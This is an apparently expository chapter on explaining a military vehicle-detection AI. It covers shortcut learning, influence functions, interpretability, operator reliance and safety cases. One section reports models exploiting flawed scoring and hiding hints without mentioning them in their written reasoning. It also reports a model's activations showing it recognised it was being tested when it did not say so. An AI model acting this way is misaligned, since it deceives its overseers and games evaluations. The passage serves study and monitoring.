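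A newer story, about a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, has a similar flaw. Ribeiro and colleagues trained that network badly on purpose, though people retell the story as an accident. They wanted to find out whether LIME would help people notice the problem, and almost all of their subjects did after seeing the explanations.

A model can learn a cue that predicts the label in its training data but not in the places where people will use it. Researchers call this shortcut learning. In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues described an image classifier that appeared to recognise horses. Heat maps showed that it was relying on a photographer's source tag in the corner of the picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs in the dataset had this tag. When the researchers pasted it onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the car a horse.

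John Zech and colleagues found another case in 2018, in a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals. Their heat maps highlighted corners of the image, including the metal markers that radiographers use to show left and right. These details helped the network identify the hospital. Pneumonia was far more common in the X-rays from one hospital than in those from another, so identifying the hospital improved the network's score without any evidence from the lungs.

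In the horse case, researchers suspected a shortcut from the heat map and confirmed it by altering the picture. People can also find a shortcut just by inspecting the training data, without any explanation method. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, recalled a friend whose early network could tell Bach's chorales from students' chorales. Minsky looked through the sheet music and noticed that the notes in one corner of the page differed between the two groups. His friend checked and agreed that the network had been using them.

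A heat map would show the detector's reliance on weather less clearly than its reliance on a source tag, because overall brightness has no location in the picture. The map might highlight the sky, or nothing in particular. A tester could still darken a set of pictures and count how many alerts appeared or disappeared, but would have to think of trying it. A record that 39,000 of the detector's images came from sunny exercises would prompt that idea sooner than a heat map would.

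### Tracing a mistake to the training images

A cue in the picture only partly explains the detector's output, because the detector must have learned to use that cue from something in training. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a paper by a group mostly from French aerospace, rail and car companies, notes that data essentially determines how a learned component behaves. Training-data attribution is an attempt to link a particular output to particular training examples.

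The best-known method is the influence function, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted from statistics to modern machine learning in 2017. It estimates how the loss on a test picture t would change if a training picture z had counted slightly more in training. In words, this is minus the gradient at the test point, times the inverse Hessian, times the gradient at the training point:

I(z, t) = − ∇ℓ(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

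Here ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training picture, and ∇ℓ(t) is the gradient of the loss on the picture of the bus with its correct label. The Hessian H is a grid of numbers that describes how the average training loss curves as the weights change. Its inverse converts the training picture's gradient into an estimated shift of all the weights, which is large in directions where the loss is nearly flat. A positive result means that counting the training picture more heavily in training would make the mistake on the bus worse.

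The single-weight model y = wx from earlier is small enough to check by hand. Its data were (1, 0) and (2, 5), and training gave w = 2. Take (1, 1) as the test point, and use the squared error as the loss. The gradient at the test point is 2, the gradient at the training point (1, 0) is 4, and the Hessian is 5. So:

I = −2 × (1/5) × 4 = −1.6

This training point therefore helped. Dividing the value above by the number of training points, two, and reversing the sign gives the estimated effect of deleting the point, which is a 0.8 rise in test loss. Retraining on (2, 5) alone gives w = 2.5 and raises the test loss from 1 to 2.25, an increase of 1.25. The formula correctly predicts an increase but underestimates its size, because deleting half the data is not a slight change.

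For the detector, the output would be a list of the 40,000 training images, ranked by their influence on the bus alert. Near the top might be flat-roofed command vehicles, or a civilian lorry that an annotator had wrongly labelled as armoured. An investigator could then look up who labelled the lorry and under which instructions.

A Hessian for 200 million weights has 4 × 10¹⁶ entries and would need about 80 petabytes of storage at two bytes per entry, so researchers approximate it. Computing a gradient for every training image takes about as much work as one more pass through the data, and storing all the gradients would take 16 terabytes. This much computation and storage is manageable for a detector. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues used an approximation on language models with up to 52 billion weights, although they searched only part of the training text for each query.

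Accuracy is a bigger concern. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards around it, and neither is reliably true of deep networks. Samyadeep Basu and colleagues found in 2020 that the estimates were fragile in these networks, and that their quality depended on the network's depth and width and on the training settings. The effect being estimated may also be unstable. Two copies of a detector that differ only in their random seed can disagree about a picture, so removing one image may matter less than changing the seed. An investigator could test a finding by removing the few hundred most influential images and retraining several copies with different seeds. If most of the copies stopped marking the bus, the images were probably part of the cause.

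Influence functions need the training data, so a ministry that failed to obtain it cannot use them. They also rank only the data they are given. The contractor can supply its own 40,000 images, but not the base model's pre-training data, which may have contributed as much to the mistake. If the detector marked the bus because it had never trained on one, the most influential images would all show other things, and the investigator would have to notice that buses were missing.

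### Features and circuits inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a trained network computes. Researchers look for features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to something a person can name, and circuits, which are the parts of the network that carry out a particular task. An engineer with the detector's weights would run thousands of pictures through it, record the activations and look for units that respond to long rectangles or rows of windows. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few patterns from a large set.

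The engineer then suppresses the pattern for long rectangles. If this removes the bus alert, and suppressing a random pattern of similar size does not, the rectangle pattern probably contributed to the alert. The engineer might conclude that some units detect a long rectangle, others detect wheels or tracks, and a later unit combines them.

This goes deeper than a heat map, but several such accounts can fit the same network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had learned the rule "exactly one of these two inputs is on", known as XOR. There is more than one way to compute it:

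(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

A network with only two hidden layers of three units each contained 85 different circuits that perfectly reproduced its behaviour. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 interpretations consistent with its activations. The researchers also worked in the other direction. They started with two candidate algorithms that give the same answers through different intermediate steps, then looked for places in the network that behaved like each one when they changed the internal values. They found 159 perfect matches, including matches for both algorithms.

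As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number. Looking for the simplest interpretation did not narrow the choice to one.

Méloux and colleagues studied toy networks and accept that large models may behave differently, but they want anyone who believes so to show why. They also consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation may be good enough if it lets people predict and control a model's behaviour, even if other explanations would do as well. Such an explanation would satisfy a tester who wants to know which vehicles the detector will get wrong next. It would be less satisfactory for an accident investigator who has to report why the detector marked the bus, because a supplier's expert could answer with a different explanation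 that fits the evidence equally well.

Some explanations of a network may describe nothing that it learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to human emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper collects similar results from AI, where feature attribution, sparse autoencoders and even tests that intervene in the network have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends treating each explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against a rival hypothesis. An engineer who finds a "long rectangle" unit in the detector should therefore check whether an untrained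 copy has one too.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, is more optimistic. In late 2026 it argued that single units in language models are easier to understand than most people had assumed. According to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), Goodfire reported that removing 92 per cent of the activations in one type of layer, starting with the weakest, raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent, and that most units had a single identifiable role. testingthewaters praises the work but doubts that anyone can tell whether it applies to commercial models with unpublished designs. Clear labels for single units also would not show that only one account of how the units work together is correct.

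### Translating activations into words

A newer approach translates activations into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the language model under study. One learns to turn a list of activations into a written description, and the other learns to turn the description back into activations. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals:

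activations → description → rebuilt activations

If the rebuilt activations closely match the originals, the description must have carried much of the information. In pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6, the method found cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, although it had not written this. The team confirmed its case studies with independent methods.

That confirmation is necessary because the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being true. A description could include a wrong detail that did not harm the rebuilding, or use a word in a sense that only the second copy could decode. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, which is encouraging but does not show how often they are false. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary work on another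 tool, which reads out the concepts in a model's middle layers. They improved it partly by filtering out spurious words.

The translation method relies on the studied model's own ability to generate text, so it does not apply directly to an image detector. It could work for a system in which a language model processes drone imagery and generates reports on it.

Large developers have moved away from trying to explain everything. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the Google DeepMind team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring the results. Anthropic's team followed on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of a network's mechanisms and now favours work likely to affect safety within about 18 months. A complete account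 has proved difficult, but translating activations into text is going better. Anthropic uses such tools to help monitor its deployed models, though the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

These teams have the weights, the training data and the people who built the models. If they cannot fully explain how a model works, neither can a defence contractor that fine-tuned a downloaded one. If a contract demanded such an explanation, companies would either not bid or submit documents that nobody could verify.

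### The model's own stated reasoning

Language models can also write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose the ministry adds one to its system to review each alert, and the model writes, "The vehicle has a long flat roof and no visible windows, so it is probably an armoured carrier." This is the easiest kind of explanation to obtain and read, but it is useful to an investigator only if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

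In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. In another experiment, they trained models on tasks with a flaw in the scoring. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of the tasks their reasoning mentioned it in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

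For the ministry's reviewer, the hint might be a line in the briefing saying that armoured vehicles were expected on that road. The reviewer could confirm the alert because of that line and still write only about the roof. An investigator could test for this by running the same picture again without the line, but this detects only the influences that someone thinks to remove.

The models in that study date from early 2025, and newer ones may be harder to follow. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable than earlier Claude models of solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can therefore do more of its reasoning without any of it appearing in the text, which is one of Anthropic's reasons for wanting monitors that read activations directly. These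 findings do not show that the 25 per cent has fallen, because they measure something different from the hint test.

### Which layers of the engineering process they reach

Earlier, the making of the detector was divided into materials, procedure and rationale. Most explanation methods study the finished model, so they reach those layers only by inference:

| Method | What the investigator needs | What it can reveal about how the detector was made |
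|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | The picture and the detector, sometimes with its weights | Nothing directly; a false cue may suggest a gap in the materials |
| Training-data attribution | The weights, the training images and their labels | Which of the supplied materials contributed to an output |
| Features and circuits | The weights and many test pictures | What training produced, but not which materials or steps produced it |
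| Stated reasoning | A model that writes text | Nothing reliable, unless the developers' notes were in its training text |

Training-data attribution is the only family of explanation methods that links a model's behaviour to part of how the model was made, its training data. A ministry can use these methods only if it already has that data, and they do not show why the developers made the choices they did.

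All four methods also start from the model, so none of them would reveal that the alert threshold had been lowered. The bus's score of 0.70 would not have raised an alert under the earlier threshold.

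## What explanations do for the people using the system

An investigator can spend weeks on the school-bus alert, but an operator watching the drone feed may have only seconds to decide whether to believe it. In tests on thousands of people, explanations often increased trust in a system both when it was right and when it was wrong. This weakens the usual argument for showing explanations to operators, which is that they will help operators doubt the system when it is wrong as well as trust it when it is right.

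### Appropriate reliance

People rely on a system appropriately when they accept its correct outputs and reject its wrong ones. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) calls accepting a wrong output over-reliance and rejecting a correct one under-reliance. It measures over-reliance as the share of the system's wrong outputs that people accept.

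Suppose 90 per cent of the detector's alerts are correct, and operators accept 85 per cent of both the correct and the incorrect ones. The ministry then adds explanations, and both acceptance rates rise to 95 per cent.

| Share of all alerts | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% | 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% |
| Wrong but accepted | 0.10 × 0.85 = 8.5% | 0.10 × 0.95 = 9.5% |
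| Correct but rejected | 13.5% | 4.5% |
| Wrong and rejected | 1.5% | 0.5% |

The operators now make the right decision on 86 per cent of alerts, up from 78 per cent, which would count as a success in a study that measured only accuracy. But over-reliance has risen from 85 to 95 per cent, and the operators are no better at telling right alerts from wrong ones. If they accepted every alert, they would be right 90 per cent of the time.

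Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In every 1,000 alerts, operators correctly confirm 90 more armoured vehicles but also wrongly confirm 10 more objects such as school buses. If wrongly accepting an alert does more than nine times as much harm as wrongly rejecting one, the explanations do more harm than good. An explanation that supported appropriate reliance would affect the acceptance rates for correct and wrong alerts differently. If operators accepted 95 per cent of correct alerts but only 40 per cent of wrong ones, accepted errors would fall to 4 per cent of all alerts.

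*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) defines automation bias as relying on an AI system more than its reliability justifies. The opposite, algorithm aversion, is preferring one's own judgement despite evidence that the algorithm should be followed. Both have contributed to deaths in military operations. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people, and Horowitz and Kahn note that established practice favoured the automated settings. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this identification under extreme stress.

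Automation bias can also lead people to overlook what a system fails to report. If the detector misses a tank, it produces no alert, so an explanation attached to each alert cannot help the operator notice the tank.

### What DARPA's programme found

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran a large programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. In the slides that introduced the programme to industry, DARPA promised that users would be able to say "I know when to trust you" and "I know why you erred" (DARPA, 2025).

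In July 2021 *Explainable AI (XAI)*, by the programme's manager, Matt Turek, summarised user studies with about 12,700 participants. Researchers guided some 1,900 of them through the experiments, and the rest worked unsupervised. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved performance only when the task was difficult enough for people to need them. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make performance worse.

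Turek also reported that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases, though the slides do not give the size of the effect. But understanding a system may not be enough. In another result, radiologists who saw examples explaining how an algorithm diagnosed a collapsed lung could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the condition itself. Similarly, an operator might learn that the detector marks long flat roofs and still be unable to tell whether a particular roof belongs to a bus.

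Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), one of the programme's teams, concluded that explanations need to be highly tailored to their scenario. A good result with radiologists is therefore weak evidence that a similar explanation would help drone operators. A review by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, found that researchers often make claims about explanations without testing them on people.

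### When explanations persuade and when they help people check

Several early studies found that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the participants. In one study, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51 per cent of the time on their own and 75 per cent with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time. They would have done better by always copying the AI, so an explanation could raise their score just by making them agree with the AI more often.

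Bansal and colleagues chose questions that people and the AI answered about equally well. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the logic questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and a confidence figure. Some also saw an explanation, given as highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

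On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time. When they also saw the AI's recommendation and confidence figure, they were right 89 per cent of the time, better than either they or the AI did alone. Adding an explanation of the recommended answer made no significant difference, with 88 per cent right. Explanations gave no significant improvement over the confidence figure in the other two tasks either, even when a person had prepared them instead of the AI.

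The average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews were a partial exception, because explanations improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could easily see most of the AI's mistakes in that task and learned to rely on it less.

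The researchers also tried explaining the two most likely answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. As intended, people then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. For both kinds of review, the AI was still right in 18 of the 25 low-confidence cases, so doubting it in general was a poor strategy. Even so, on the beer reviews, 70 per cent of participants who saw the best version of these explanations found the AI's help useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only the recommendation and confidence figure. A ministry could therefore find that operators like the explanations even if their decisions have not improved.

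Vasconcelos and colleagues thought people might ignore explanations because checking them took as much effort as doing the task. They tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit, was right 80 per cent of the time, and in some versions also highlighted its route. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route passed through a wall.

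The highlighted route did not reduce over-reliance in small or medium mazes, but it did in the largest (50 by 50 squares), because following a coloured line took much less effort than solving the maze. Written directions such as "left, up, right" described the same route but were hard to follow, and worked no better than no explanation. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw that version. Paying 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct answer also reduced over-reliance, so participants seem to have weighed the effort of checking against the reward.

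These results fit with those of Bansal and colleagues if an explanation's usefulness depends on whether it exposes the error. A line through a wall proves that the suggested route is wrong, even to someone who does not know the right exit. A heat map over the roof of the bus cannot show that the label is wrong, because the map could look much the same for an armoured carrier. The maze researchers could also guarantee that every wrong answer came with a visible fault. The ministry cannot expect this from its detector, whose explanations may not even be faithful.

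### Results across many experiments

The AI in these experiments is now old or was simulated, and each experiment covered only a few tasks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different tasks, they used a standard measure called Hedges' g:

g ≈ (average score with AI − average score in the comparison) / standard deviation

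On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference. Explanations may still matter in particular tasks, because results varied widely and the effects could cancel out if an explanation helps in one task and misleads in another.

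Skill at the task mattered much more. The 2024 analysis describes a study that used the same procedure for several tasks. In bird identification, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, but together they reached 69 per cent, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, teaching operators to recognise vehicles from the air might improve their reliance on the detector more than teaching them to read heat maps.

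Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers reporting more recent experiments on people working with generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). This time, however, the gains over people working alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation.

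That finding is more favourable to explanations than the 2024 result, but it does not establish that explanations improved anyone's judgement. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from those without them in other ways. Gains over people working alone were also largest where the AI performed better than the people. In such cases, an explanation can raise accuracy by making people accept more of the AI's outputs, both right and wrong, as in the worked example. To rule this out, researchers have to report acceptance of right and wrong outputs separately.

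### Experiments with a military task

Horowitz and Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, used AI advice in a security setting. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. They could then change their answer, usually after receiving advice that was randomly right or wrong and that the researchers said came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst.

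People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after about 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations. The figure peaked at 25 per cent among people with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge can make people overconfident in AI. But some of these changes corrected a mistake, so the percentages measure how much the advice influenced people, not how often it misled them.

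Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under from the earlier study who had attended university. On the easier pictures, where people could check the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for the public. These estimates adjust for differences in age, sex, attitudes to AI, background in AI and accuracy in practice.

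The cadets' training may explain the gap, but the experiment cannot prove it, because the public had answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and came from nine countries instead of one. The cadets were also students answering a survey rather than officers in combat.

Kahn and colleagues found no such gap in algorithm aversion. Both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45 per cent of the rounds counted. That figure probably exaggerates their distrust, because the count seems to include rounds in which a cadet already agreed with the advice and had no reason to change anything. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have included it. The researchers counted 516.

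The experiments tested the effect of a statement about the adviser's testing, not explanations of its individual outputs. The researchers told participants either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that it was still being tested. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the comparison group responded about equally to both descriptions. This suggests that at least some military users will take a short statement about a system's testing into account, though such a statement is useful only if it is true.

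### What an operator can use in seconds

Participants in the explanation experiments usually had more time than a busy operator would. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, they took about 17 seconds on each review and about a minute on each logic question. At a typical reading speed of four words a second, an operator would need ten seconds to read a 40-word explanation, which is all the time allowed under the longer limit in the aircraft experiments.

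An operator with only a few seconds can use only information they can check at a glance. An enlarged picture of the vehicle might be more useful than an explanation, because the operator could look for a row of windows. Like the blue line in the maze, the picture would make a mistake easy to spot, though it would not show how the detector works.

Operators can look at a heat map quickly but need time to interpret it, so heat maps belong mainly in training. There, operators can compare many maps and learn that the detector reacts to long flat roofs. In the field, they could then treat any long civilian vehicle as a warning sign without needing a map. Explanations that point to training images, and accounts of a model's internal workings, take even longer to interpret, so they suit the people who plan missions or write the training course.

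Confidence figures are quick to read, but the evidence for them is mixed. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, people who saw an AI's recommendation with a confidence figure did better than they did alone and better than the AI did alone. However, every recommendation came with a figure, so the improvement may have come from the recommendation. The 2024 analysis found no significant average benefit from showing confidence.

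A confidence figure also has to be calibrated, meaning about 70 per cent of the alerts marked "70 per cent" should be correct. Bansal and colleagues had to adjust their AI's figures because the originals were poorly calibrated. If the contractor calibrated the detector only on desert pictures, its figures could be badly wrong in a suburb. The bus alert's score of 0.70 would then not mean the vehicle had a 70 per cent chance of being armoured.

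A statement of the system's limits can warn operators before a mission about conditions in which its alerts may be unreliable. Operators can read "Not tested in towns or at night" in a second or two, and then they know when to be suspicious of every alert, including the confident ones. To write such a warning, the ministry needs the test results and, ideally, the development record, which can therefore benefit operators who never see it.

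Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's answer or explanation, for example by imposing a short wait. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which such measures reduced over-reliance but also made people reject correct advice more often. Participants performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. A forced wait could also be dangerous when an operator has only ten seconds.

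People and AI might also do better if each handled a different part of the task. In the 2026 analysis, experiments with some division of labour showed larger gains, though this result was also exploratory. For instance, the detector could search hours of video for possible vehicles, and the operator could judge what each one was.

Practice with known failures might prepare operators for the detector's weaknesses. The ministry could show them the school bus, other vehicles with long roofs and some real armoured carriers, and tell them after each decision whether they were right. The experiments described here provide only indirect evidence for this, such as the book reviews, where people may have learned from the AI's obvious mistakes.

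Operators of a good detector need such practice more, because they see few errors at work. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. But training that includes many detector errors could also teach operators to reject correct alerts, so instructors should tell them how often the detector is wrong in actual use.

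The ministry can test whether any of these measures works by giving operators a mixture of alerts it knows to be right or wrong and recording how many of each they accept. The test needs many wrong alerts. With only 20, an acceptance rate of 85 per cent has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish it reliably from 95 per cent. With 200 independent decisions on wrong alerts, the standard error falls to about 2.5 points, and the ministry could probably detect an increase like the one in the worked example.

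## What explainability adds to a safety argument

Before fielding the detector, the ministry has to combine the safety evidence from operator trials with the test scores, the contractor's records and anything it has learned about how the detector works. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and defence often do this by writing a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

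### Building a safety case

A safety case consists of a claim, evidence such as test reports, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. A broad claim is hard to support directly, so a safety case usually divides it into narrower ones.

For the detector, the main claim might be that false alerts add only a tolerable risk to civilians when crews use it over open desert in daylight. Two narrower claims could be that the detector marks fewer than 1 in 10,000 civilian vehicles as armoured, and that operators reject most of these false alerts. If operators accept 85 per cent of wrong alerts, as in the earlier worked example on reliance, the second claim is false. Operators would then accept false alerts for up to about 1 in 11,800 civilian vehicles, so they would add very little protection.

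People can also write a safety case without properly checking whether the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published a method for machine learning in 2021, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). It has six stages, and each one produces part of the safety case. A version for the detector might look like this:

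| AMLAS stage | Claim about the detector | Evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The ministry knows how a false alert could lead to harm | Hazard analysis; description of where crews will fly | Development record |
| Safety requirements | Marking fewer than 1 in 10,000 civilian vehicles keeps the risk tolerable | Calculation based on the hazard analysis | Development record |
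| Data management | The images suit the desert in daylight, and their labels are correct | Datasheet and deletion log; recheck of a sample of labels | Development record; test result |
| Model learning | The developers had good reasons for choosing this version, and it does not rely on false cues | Training log; scores of all 12 versions; heat maps, followed up by altering the pictures | Development record; test result; explanation |
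| Model verification | The detector meets the requirement on images its developers never saw | Independent test | Test result |
| Deployment | It still meets the requirement with the real camera, threshold and crews | Trial flights; operator trials; logs kept in service | Test result; record kept in service |

Explanations appear in only one row, and a ministry could support the claim about false cues without them if it tested enough altered pictures. Development records appear in most of the rows, partly because they show how far to trust the test results, which an assessor can't tell from the scores alone. The contractor used the desert test to choose the ninth version, so the same test can't also serve as independent verification. The false-alarm counts stopped applying once somebody lowered the alert threshold.

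European aviation guidance gives explanations a larger role. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024, and in November 2025 it proposed formal specifications for trustworthy AI. In the concept paper, EASA asks for "learning assurance", meaning evidence that developers managed the data, training and verification properly. It also distinguishes the explanations that developers and investigators need from those that pilots and other users need during operations. The applicant has to provide a way to record the operational data that investigators need to explain the system's behaviour afterwards.

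EASA does not regulate military aircraft, but a defence ministry can adopt its guidance voluntarily. French defence procurement officials took part in the certification work by Delseny and colleagues. The group lists explainability as one of seven main challenges in certifying machine learning. The other six include data quality, robustness and the difficulty of specifying what a learned component should do. The group considered only models that finish learning before they enter service and left out cybersecurity, so its analysis does not cover an enemy who tampers with the data.

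### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the detector wrongly marks a fraction p of civilian vehicles. If the ministry tests it on n civilian vehicles, independently of one another, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A clean run of 300 trials supports a failure rate below 1 in 100, and showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the ministry would then need about 47,000 trials in total to support the claim of 1 in 10,000.

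The trials also have to be independent. A drone video can supply 30,000 frames in under 20 minutes, but if those frames show only 100 vehicles and the detector gets each vehicle either always right or always wrong, the ministry has only 100 independent trials. The upper bound is then 3 per cent, 300 times higher than if every frame counted as a trial.

Testing alone cannot show that the most critical systems are safe enough. Civil aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years on a single machine. Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument about life-critical software in 1993. Aviation regulators therefore also examine how developers specified, wrote and checked the software, which is a good precedent for asking a military supplier for development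 records.

### When the test no longer applies

The 3/n rule applies only to conditions like those in the test. Suppose buses make up 1 in 30,000 civilian vehicles in the desert, and the detector marks half of all buses as armoured. If it makes no other mistakes, its true failure rate there is 1 in 60,000, well within the requirement, and it has about a 61 per cent chance of passing all 30,000 trials. If the crew then flies the same detector over a town where 1 in 100 vehicles is a bus, the failure rate rises to 1 in 200, which is 50 times the limit, even though the test was conducted honestly.

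An enemy who chooses the conditions can make a detector fail far more often than it did in random tests. If one camouflage pattern in 10,000 hides a tank from the detector, random testing will probably need thousands of patterns to find it. An enemy who finds that pattern can paint it on every tank. The detector would then miss nearly all of them, even though its average failure rate across all patterns is tiny.

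Updates weaken the inference too. If the contractor updates the detector every month, the ministry needs 360,000 clean trials a year to get fresh evidence for each version. It could reuse old results only if it had reason to believe that the update had not changed the relevant behaviour. Reusing the same test pictures can also weaken the evidence, because the contractor may gradually adapt the detector to them.

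Knowing how the contractor made the detector can fill some of these gaps. If the development record shows that the training images contain no buses, a tester can photograph some. If half of all buses trigger a false alert, five independent pictures would have a 97 per cent chance of exposing the fault. Without the record, the tester might have to rely on a bus turning up among 30,000 desert vehicles. A record of each update also helps the ministry decide which tests to repeat. If an update changed only the colour of the alert on the screen, the model's earlier test results still stand, though the ministry may want to repeat the operator trials.

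Knowing the mechanism could also help the ministry predict how the detector will treat vehicles that nobody has tested. If engineers established that the detector responds to tracks and turrets and ignores roof length, the ministry would have some reason to expect it to handle buses, coaches and long lorries. But the engineers would have to show that their account was faithful and left out no other cue. As the experiments on small networks showed, several accounts can fit the same behaviour, and they may predict different things about a vehicle the network has never seen. An account of the mechanism is therefore most useful as a source of new tests.

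### The argument that safety requires explainability

Many policies assume that an unexplainable system cannot be safe enough for war. Written out in full, the argument might run:

1. A ministry should field a system that could contribute to deaths only if it has good grounds to expect an acceptably low failure rate in use.
2. Where failures must be very rare or conditions change, tests alone do not provide those grounds.
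3. Knowledge of how the system works, or of how its developers made it, can provide what the tests lack.
4. Nothing else can.
5. Explainability provides this knowledge.
6. The ministry should therefore field such systems only if they are explainable.

Few people would reject the demand for good grounds, and the arithmetic above supports the claim that tests have limits. But these limits matter less where occasional mistakes are tolerable. For example, a few hundred trials may be enough for a program that sorts maintenance requests, if 1 wrong answer in 100 does no harm.

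Other measures can help fill the gap. The ministry can forbid crews to use the detector outside the tested conditions, and it can require a second sensor to confirm each alert. If a thermal detector and the ordinary one each pass 300 clean trials, each probably has a failure rate below 1 in 100, and if they fail independently, both would be wrong about the same vehicle less than once in 10,000. Showing this takes 600 trials, instead of the 30,000 that a single detector would need. But two detectors trained on pictures from the same archive might both fail on buses, so the ministry would need to know where their training data came from before it could multiply the rates.

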